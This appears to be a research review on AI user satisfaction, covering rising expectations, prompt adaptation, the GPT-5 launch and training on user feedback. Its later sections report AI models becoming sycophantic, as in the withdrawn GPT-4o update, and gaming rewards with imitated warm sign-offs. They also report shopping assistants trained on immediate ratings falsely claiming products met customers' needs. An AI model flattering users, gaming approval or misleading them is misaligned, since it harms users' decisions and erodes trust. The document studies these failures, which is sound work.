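If performance (P) and expectations (E) both rise by one point, satisfaction still rises by a. For satisfaction to stay level, expectations have to rise (a + b)/b times as fast as performance, or three times as fast with the earlier weights of a = 1 and b = 0.5. Satisfaction could also stay level without such a steep rise in expectations if users give the model harder tasks. A user who moves from summaries to whole budget proposals may see no increase in P, because the better model is doing more difficult work.

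### Good and bad interactions over time

The best evidence that better models make users more satisfied comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's consumer plans. The study didn't survey users, but used GPT-5 to infer their satisfaction from their next message and label each interaction good, bad or unknown. For example, "Thanks, that works" would suggest a good interaction, and "No, I meant the budget" a bad one.

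Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025, according to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a summary of the study. Among interactions labeled good or bad, the share of bad ones fell from about 25% to under 20%. The labels correlated with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth*.

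The ratio was above 7 for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia, which includes making images. A change in what people ask for could therefore raise the overall ratio even if no answer got better. Technical help did fall from nearly 12% of messages to about 5% in a year. But if messages with a ratio of 4 had replaced the lost technical requests, the share of good interactions would have risen by only about half a percentage point, not the five or so observed. Growth in multimedia requests would have lowered the ratio.

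Other explanations for the rise in satisfaction are harder to rule out. Personal use grew from 53% to more than 70% of messages, and requests for information or advice, which had better satisfaction ratios than requests to produce something, also became more common. Users may also have learned to write better prompts. Still, a user's thanks or complaint depends on what they expected, so if the labels are roughly right, expectations did not rise fast enough to stop satisfaction from rising, at least until the month before GPT-5 came out.

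OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) charts topics, intentions and work use in ChatGPT up to September 2026, but not how well the interactions went. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives some support to the view that users will ask for more. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

Neither figure measures satisfaction. The task count is cumulative, so it can never fall. More messages may mean more failed attempts. Students in the MonitrLLM pilot sent about twice as many messages in failed conversations as in successful ones.

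### Opinion on Reddit

Public discussion of OpenAI became more negative over a longer period. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 on 20 Reddit forums. They used a language model to label the sentiment of posts that mentioned only one system.

The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% to 46%, mostly because the neutral share fell. Google's trend was similar but less steep. For Anthropic, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, while the positive share rose from roughly 20% to 35%. All three companies released much stronger models in these years, so model quality alone doesn't determine what people write about the models.

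In the weeks around an OpenAI release, the share of positive posts rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points and the share of negative posts fell by 0.5. Most of the long decline must therefore have happened between releases. In the about 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for instance, negative posts steadily increased and positive ones declined. People may have got used to a model and started to notice its faults. But OpenAI also changed features and usage limits between releases, and the people posting in 2024 were not necessarily those who had posted in 2023.

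Reddit posts and OpenAI's labels also measure different things. Someone can thank ChatGPT for a recipe and then complain on Reddit about its usage limits, while a user with no complaints may never post.

The Information reported in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that ChatGPT usage once surged after every big upgrade, because people easily found ways to get useful responses from the new model. Several OpenAI employees said later gains in intelligence didn't seem to matter to most users. This fits the summary example, since a more intelligent model still lacks information about what the boss is deciding.

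### How much of an upgrade comes from the user?

People also change their prompts when they get a better model, so better results may come partly from the new prompts. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects in a December 2023 experiment with two OpenAI image generators, both now long out of date.

The researchers recruited 2,059 people online and analysed the results of 1,893. Each person saw one of 15 target pictures and wrote at least ten prompts to recreate it as closely as possible, with a bonus for the best fifth. Each used either DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts first, without knowing which. A program scored how similar each image was to the target, averaging over ten images per prompt because the same prompt gives different images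 each time.

DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much the prompts mattered, Jahani and colleagues replayed them, running each group's prompts on both generators. The table shows average scores relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2:

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
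|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on DALL-E 3 raised the score by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. The prompts stayed the same, so this part of the gain came from the new model. Replacing the old prompts with those of DALL-E 3 users raised the score by another 0.0079, which is 48% of the total gain according to the paper's results and 49% according to its abstract.

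How much of the gain comes from the prompts and how much from the model depends on which changes first. If the prompts change first, while people are still using DALL-E 2, the gain is only 0.0020, or 12% of the total, and could be due to chance. Switching to DALL-E 3 then adds the other 88%. The longer prompts helped mainly because DALL-E 3 could use the extra detail, so much of the gain depends on both the user and the model.

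The estimate that the prompts account for about half of the total gain is also imprecise. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.015, or between 6% and 90% of the gain.

### Will better models need less effort?

Jahani and colleagues also model how much effort a user should put into prompts. Let θ be the model's capacity, s the user's skill, x their effort and k the cost of each unit of effort. The quality of the result is 1 − e^(−θsx), and the user chooses x to maximise quality minus cost:

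Best effort = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

Resulting quality = 1 − k/(θs)

The paper states that effort rises with the model's capacity. In the formula, though, this holds only until θs reaches about 2.7 times k, and effort falls after that. For a user with s = 1 and k = 0.1, the results are:

| Capacity (θ) | Best effort | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 2.3 | 0.90 |

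When a model is poor, most of the effort users put into prompting is wasted, so an improvement gives them a reason to try harder. Once the model is good, a short prompt produces most of what they want, and extra effort adds little. The longer prompts in the experiment are consistent with the first stage, while the optimists are in effect predicting the second. But the formula assumes that the task stays the same. Users who save effort on an easy summary may spend it on a more ambitious task and have as much trouble as before.

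### What automatic rewriting did to the gain

In the experiment, results got worse when another model adapted users' prompts, which a developer might do so that users don't have to adapt to each model themselves. DALL-E 3 users whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote scored only 0.0069 above DALL-E 2 users, so rewriting removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or slightly changed the meaning.

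The task was a hard test for rewriting because any invented detail moves the image further from the target. Someone who only wants an attractive picture might welcome the additions. Rewriting can also work well when it sticks to what the user said. Liu and colleagues tested a mediator on text conversations. It collected facts the user had already given and recovered more than half of the loss from piecemeal instructions.

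Jahani and colleagues measured similarity to a picture, not satisfaction, and left text models to future research. The closest evidence on text comes from Ma and colleagues, who found that a stronger model's output reflected people's stated requirements more closely. This is the same pattern, in which a better prompt improves the output more when the model is better. However, they did not test whether people change their prompts when the model changes.

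### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many ChatGPT users were furious. Anticipation had been growing since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap and outlined the improvements planned for GPT-5. The launch announcement called GPT-5 the "smartest, fastest, and most useful model yet".

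*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) quotes William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, who said each earlier version had been "a massive jump" but GPT-5 "was not noticeably better". Falcon thought this was why people were upset.

Users had to deal with two other changes. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of stronger and weaker models, though many users assumed it was a single one. A program called a router decided which model would answer. It replaced a list of models to choose from, which Altman had called a "very confusing mess". OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, the previous default, for most users.

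The complaints fall into three groups, and OpenAI responded to each within about a week:

| Complaint | What users reported | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Weaker, slower or inconsistent answers | Fixed the router and raised usage limits |
| Familiarity | A colder tone, lost companions and disrupted work | Brought back GPT-4o for paying users and worked on a warmer GPT-5 |
| Control | No choice of model, and no way to see which one had answered | Added Auto, Fast and Thinking modes and promised to show which model was answering |

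Some of the complaints about ability were justified. Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025) reports that Altman said the router "wasn't working as intended" and had made GPT-5 seem less intelligent. A product can therefore contain a stronger model and still give some users worse answers than before. One company founder told Goldman that good routing "feels like magic" and bad routing "feels broken". The router also made GPT-5's ability harder to predict, because similar questions could go to models of different strength.

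A better router would not have helped people who missed GPT-4o itself. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14. About 13% of the posts expressed dependence on GPT-4o for work, 27% expressed attachment to it, and 6% expressed both. Of the posts that expressed either, about 62% expressed only attachment.

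One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Others had spent time learning GPT-4o's quirks and developing prompts around them. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for work had been a mistake, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over GPT-5 Rollout, Brings Back GPT-4o for Unhappy Users*. In the replay experiment's terms, these users had lost the benefit of prompts adapted to the old model and had not yet adapted to the new one.

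Many users also objected to having no choice. Lai argues that taking away the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified 57,419 posts from the same movement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes, 36.7% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship and 29.3% cited users' rights.

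Neither study can show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT users in general. People who used the hashtag already wanted GPT-4o back, and someone whose only complaint was a slow or wrong answer had little reason to use it. Lai's posts also came from only 381 accounts.

Users may also have misdescribed what they missed. They often called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether the newer models had become less empathetic and found that they had not. But a reply can be as empathetic as before by a clinical standard and still feel unfamiliar.

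Opinion of OpenAI on Reddit recovered around the release of GPT-5.1, which Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe as backlash and recovery. The episode is clear evidence that a stronger model can make some people less satisfied, but weaker evidence that high expectations were the cause. The router fault, the new tone and the loss of choice would have annoyed even people who had expected very little.

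### When a model does exactly what it was told

A model that follows instructions better can disappoint users by following them too literally. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1, from April 2025, warned developers that the model took instructions more literally than earlier models, which had inferred more of what people meant. Prompts written for other models might therefore need changing. Anthropic's guide to its Claude 4 models, released the following month, advised customers who wanted the models to go beyond the request, as older ones had, to ask for that explicitly.

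Suppose the user with the project report has a saved prompt that begins "Summarise this in five lines." An older model sometimes added a sixth line for something important, such as a cost overrun. A newer model follows the instruction better by always stopping at five lines, but it may leave out the overrun and so give the user a worse summary.

A small calculation shows who gains from a stricter model. Imagine that the old model meets 90% of stated requirements and 60% of unstated ones, while the new model meets 99% and 40%. These figures are only illustrative. For a task with five requirements, the average number met is:

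| Requirements stated | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 of 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The upgrade hurts a user who keeps the short prompt and helps one who writes down every requirement. With these numbers, the new model does better only when the user states more than about twice as many requirements as they leave out. Developers can read a guide and revise a prompt they use thousands of times, but most chat users will never see the guide and may conclude that the new model is worse.

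Developers could train models to get better at both following instructions and guessing what users want. These aims conflict mainly when an instruction poorly expresses what the user wants. If a user asks for five lines but needs six, the model has to break the instruction or leave something out, unless it mentions the problem.

### Telling rising quality from rising expectations

A yearly satisfaction survey can't settle the disagreement, because a flat result could mean that nothing changed or that quality and expectations rose together. Researchers could adapt the replay method to find out. They would need a set of prompts and answers from, say, 2024, with the ratings people gave at the time. In 2026 they would ask similar people to rate the same answers again, mixed with a current model's answers to the same prompts, without saying which were which. The results might look like this:

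| | Rated in 2024 | Rated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from 2024 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Answers from 2026 | – | 5.1 |

In this invented example, users' rising standards lowered their rating of the old answers by 0.8 points, from 5.0 to 4.2. The new answers were better, so users rated them 0.9 points higher, at 5.1. An ordinary survey would have shown only the rise from 5.0 to 5.1.

This design keeps the tasks fixed, so it would miss any move to harder requests. To measure that move, a developer could keep a small random group of users on the old model for a few months while the rest switched to the new one, without telling users which model they had. Both groups would say how well they expected each task to go and then how satisfied they were afterwards, and researchers would rate how hard the requests were. If users of the new model took on harder work and ended up no more satisfied, that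 would support the sceptics' explanation. The GPT-5 launch couldn't provide this comparison because OpenAI moved most users at once and told them.

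## How much dissatisfaction goes unseen, and should models be trained to reduce it?

Experiments like these ask users how satisfied they are, but companies and researchers usually have only a log of what people typed and clicked. If one user notices that the summary leaves out the cost overrun, adds it by hand and closes the chat, while another notices nothing and sends the summary to the boss, their logs look the same.

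A conversation log may not show annoyance that users keep to themselves or failures they never notice. Training a model to get better reactions from users could reduce the annoyance but leave the unnoticed failures as they are, or add to them.

### Failures that draw no complaint

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) define an invisible failure as a case where something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it. They analysed 168,563 English WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the quality of each conversation and added whichever of 28 tags applied, such as false confidence by the model or an explicit correction by the user.

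The labelling model found that 29,640 conversations (18%) had failed to meet the user's goal. In 78% of these, it found no complaint, correction or other overt reaction. Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types, which can overlap:

- The drift: the model pursues a goal related to the user's, but not the same one. This is the most common type.
- The confidence trap: the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence, and the user accepts it.
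- The silent mismatch: the model misunderstands the request, gets a fact wrong or avoids the task without openly refusing.
- The death spiral: the conversation repeats itself.
- The contradiction unravel: the model contradicts itself.
- The walkaway: the user abandons the conversation.
- The partial recovery: part of the task succeeds, or the model corrects itself, but the user still doesn't reach the goal.
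- The mystery failure: the user doesn't reach the goal, and no other tag explains why.

The 78% figure depends heavily on short conversations. In about 64% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react in writing. Among longer conversations, 54.7% of failures were invisible. If every failure in a one-message conversation counts as invisible, about half of all failures must have happened in those conversations.

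The figure also doesn't measure dissatisfaction, as Potts and Sudhof acknowledge, because a model made the judgements and nobody asked the users. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, confirmed 93% of a sample of 1,038 failures and rated another 2% as plausible, but it had only the same text as the first. It also rated 94% of the failures as ones that would probably persist with a more capable model, mainly because the chat model had answered when it should have pointed out an ambiguity. Researchers could test that prediction by applying the same labels to conversations with current models.

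In the Stanford study of Claude conversations, by contrast, users usually tried to recover from friction. The two results may be compatible, because a labelling model can spot friction most easily when the user reacts to it. The Stanford count may therefore have missed much of the friction that users let pass.

### Detecting dissatisfaction from the next message

Even when users write again, their messages may not reveal how they feel. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can detect dissatisfaction that users had reported themselves, using 107 English conversations from Kim and colleagues' dataset. The task was to pick out the user messages that came directly after a reply the user had marked as disappointing. These made up 147 of the 824 user messages (17.8%).

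A detector ranks messages by how likely they seem to have followed a disappointing reply, and someone decides how far down the list to flag. Precision is the share of flagged messages that did follow a disappointing reply. Of all the messages that followed a disappointing reply, recall is the share that were flagged. Flagging further down the list raises recall but usually lowers precision by letting in more false alarms.

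Saito and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about 17.8% because that is the share of such messages in any random selection.

| Text given to the detector | Best score |
|---|---|
| The model's reply only | 32.0% |
| The user's next message only | 33.1% |
| The reply and the next message | 33.0% |
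| The user's previous and next messages | 33.2% |

At a precision of 33%, two out of three flagged messages are false alarms. The best detector did almost as well when given only the model's reply, without the user's response. The differences between the rows are much smaller than the variation between random splits of the data.

Given instructions and at most two examples, GPT-5.1 scored no higher than 26.1%. A noisy detector can still show a trend across a very large number of messages, as in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, if its errors stay much the same over time. But it is unreliable for judging any one user.

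Some methods scored much higher when they also had the user's previous message. The score of one method, which looked for messages that differed from their nearest neighbours, rose from 20.0% to 32.8%. In one conversation, a user asked in capital letters for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, got one, and replied "SHORTER". The word means little by itself, but after a request for a bio it shows that the user found the reply too long.

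A change of style can also be a clue, as when someone who has been writing full questions turns curt. Messages that became easier to detect with this extra context averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for messages that were easy to detect anyway, and their style had changed more. Some of that change may be due to their length, because the researchers averaged style over the words in each message, and an average over fewer words varies more by chance. Users who repeat themselves show little change in style. One asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then "5 more", and was dissatisfied with the reply in between.

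The dataset is small and dates from the time of GPT-3.5. Messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data. The previous message did not help in the Polish, Spanish and Japanese datasets, but those had only 6 to 26 conversations each. With more data, a detector might do considerably better than 33%.

### What users thought but did not type

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people, recruited online, what they were thinking while they chatted with a model. Each person did two tasks of their own choice, with ten minutes for each, and talked to one of 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which. They recorded their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to replies in notes the model never saw.

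The participants wrote 10,174 notes in 2,155 conversations. A language model sorted the reactions into five types:

| Reaction | Share |
|---|---|
| Affirmation | 72.2% |
| Content not relevant enough | 11.9% |
| Poor presentation or style | 6.4% |
| Scope too broad or too narrow | 6.1% |
| Partial satisfaction | 3.4% |

About a quarter of the reactions named a specific fault, but users often didn't mention it to the model. One inexperienced traveller asked for help preparing for a trip to a conference and got a standard checklist. The traveller privately thought it was generic and noticed that it ignored the conference, but replied only by asking for a more structured breakdown.

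Jin and colleagues had a language model score how fully each message expressed the user's reaction to the previous reply, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 2.00. In the same conversations, they found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes and 450 in the messages. If the notes include all 450, users left 55% of their dissatisfaction out of their messages.

Taking notes may have changed these numbers. The researchers point out that people who expect to write down their thoughts may form sharper opinions than usual. Someone who has just complained in a private note may also feel less need to complain to the model, which would exaggerate the gap. Users also couldn't note errors they missed, so "affirmation" includes people who were pleased with a wrong answer.

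### How reactions become training signals

A developer can train a model on users' reactions in much the same way as on labelers' rankings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can attach to replies from its Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of replies get one.

They collected a million replies, chosen so that a tenth had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Then they trained a chat model with rewards for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

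In a live test, the version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none. If users originally gave hearts to 0.1% of replies, that is about three more hearts per 10,000 replies. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in the paper's results, although its introduction says the trained models maintained them. The model's tone became bubblier, and over-optimised versions added closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so the model had learned to imitate those endings rather than earn hearts with better replies.

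The method also treats every reply without a heart as a negative example, so it counts a user who found the answer useful and went back to work the same as one who gave up.

Follow-up messages contain more information than a heart reaction, because users sometimes explain what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, to address the complaints. They then trained smaller models on the rewrites and compared them with models trained on the stronger model's fresh answers to the same prompts.

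Using the complaints in WildChat data improved the small model Mistral-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 5.77 to 6.32. But its score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes may have made models worse at following requests that were already clear.

The feedback was also hard to identify. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that human annotators marked as feedback. Praise was sometimes misleading, because some users praised a model for complying with harmful requests.

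Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of judging it is at fault. They planted errors in good answers, and had a small model (Qwen3-8B) and a larger one (Gemini 3 Flash) revise them with and without a user's complaint. Then they repeated the test with complaints from real conversations. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem:

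| | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. In the real cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, Gemini preferred that revision 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for the larger one. A developer who relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that feedback was useless.

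The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. A model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed well with a human's on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). The test on real complaints also favours the revision that used the complaint, because it counts a problem as fixed when the revision does what the complaint asked.

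Don-Yehiya and colleagues also set aside about half of the real complaints because they applied only to the person who made them. For example, a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan had not shown that every pasta recipe should be vegan. "Keep the cost overrun" is the same kind of complaint. It helps the model fix this summary, but training the model to include cost overruns in every summary would make it worse.

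Users' private notes may make better training data than their messages. Jin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on replies rewritten to address users' complaints, and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Its win rate rose from 22.5% to 43.6% when the complaints came from messages and to 48.1% when they came from private notes. The notes contained more than twice as many complaints, so some of the extra gain may come from having more data.

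### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too ready to flatter users and agree with them. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

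The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests before the release looked good, though none tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

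The case shows clearly that a developer may have to withdraw a version that did well in user trials. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the flattery, because several things changed at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. User feedback also helped to expose the problem, as one of the signals OpenAI monitored over the two days after the release. By the end of those two days, the company had enough evidence to act.

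### Is approval evidence that users were well served?

The case for training on satisfaction is that only the user knows whether an answer worked. A labeler who reads "a short summary for my boss" can't tell whether the summary worked, and a benchmark can't measure it. Han and colleagues argue that the usual labelers follow guidelines that may not reflect what everyday users care about. They also found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart went with 8% higher odds of returning. Returning suggests that the answers were good, since users have had time to find out, but they may also return out of habit or because they enjoy the company.

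Critics reply that approval rewards whatever pleases people at the time, including flattery and confident mistakes. A simple example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose users give 5 to an answer that seems right, 1 to an answer they notice is wrong and 3 to an honest "I don't know". A model that is right with probability q, and whose errors users notice with probability n, can expect this rating if it guesses:

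5 − 4(1 − q)n

If the model is right only 40% of the time and users notice half of its errors, guessing scores 3.8 on average, and training will favour it over admitting ignorance. If users notice every error, the average falls to 2.6, and training will favour admitting ignorance instead. Real users may rate such admissions lower than in this example, since participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment preferred wrong answers to refusals.

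Evidence from real ratings supports the critics. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for Claude conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, replacing the user's own moral judgement or leading the user to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

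Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on the model's words, which they often regretted. For example, some sent a message the model had written and then felt that "it wasn't me". Ratings were higher than average when users had adopted false beliefs, though most of these users showed no regret. The ratings seem to have reflected harm mainly when users recognised it.

Each person rated only the conversation they had, so the comparison can't show that users would have liked a more careful reply less. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not clearly change the share of risky ones. Optimizing for approval alone therefore seems more dangerous than optimizing for a reward that combines approval with other aims.

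Users are good judges of whether a reply is too long, has the wrong format or misses what they meant, and most of the complaints in *ThoughtTrace* are about these problems. They are much worse at judging facts they had to ask about, or advice whose results they haven't seen. A developer can therefore learn a lot from a complaint that the model misread a request, but should be more careful with a thumbs-up for a medical answer.

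### Asking again after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models as shopping assistants with two kinds of feedback, both from a larger language model playing the customer. The larger model rated the conversation immediately for one version, and for the other only after learning whether the product met the customer's needs.

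The assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and this assistant claimed that two of the televisions had it. The assistant trained on later ratings correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after they learned whether the product met their requirements, and buyers could then return it:

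| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given before the outcome didn't show which assistant was misleading people. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but the test was easy in some ways. The purchases were imaginary, and the researchers gave each shopper a requirement that a product either met or didn't. The models were also small and are now old.

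Other outcomes take longer to appear. In a randomised trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt better straight after talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than after talking to one that avoided it. This benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and talking to the relationship-seeking AI did not improve their psychological or social health. Ratings from the first few sessions would have favoured that AI. The trial measured later outcomes but did not use them to train a model.

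CollabLLM's reward also covers more than the immediate reply, but only the next few turns, before anyone has used the document. OpenAI took a different approach after the GPT-4o update, promising to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It gave no results showing how well these measures work.

In the project report example, the user would have to rate the summary after the boss had read it. A developer could ask a small random sample of users a few days later whether they had used an answer and what they had to change. Many wouldn't reply, and those who did might blame the model for a decision that went badly for other reasons. Simulating the outcome, as *RLHS* does, avoids the wait. But a simulated boss would notice that the summary left out the cost overrun only if someone had specified in the simulation that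 she was deciding on a budget.
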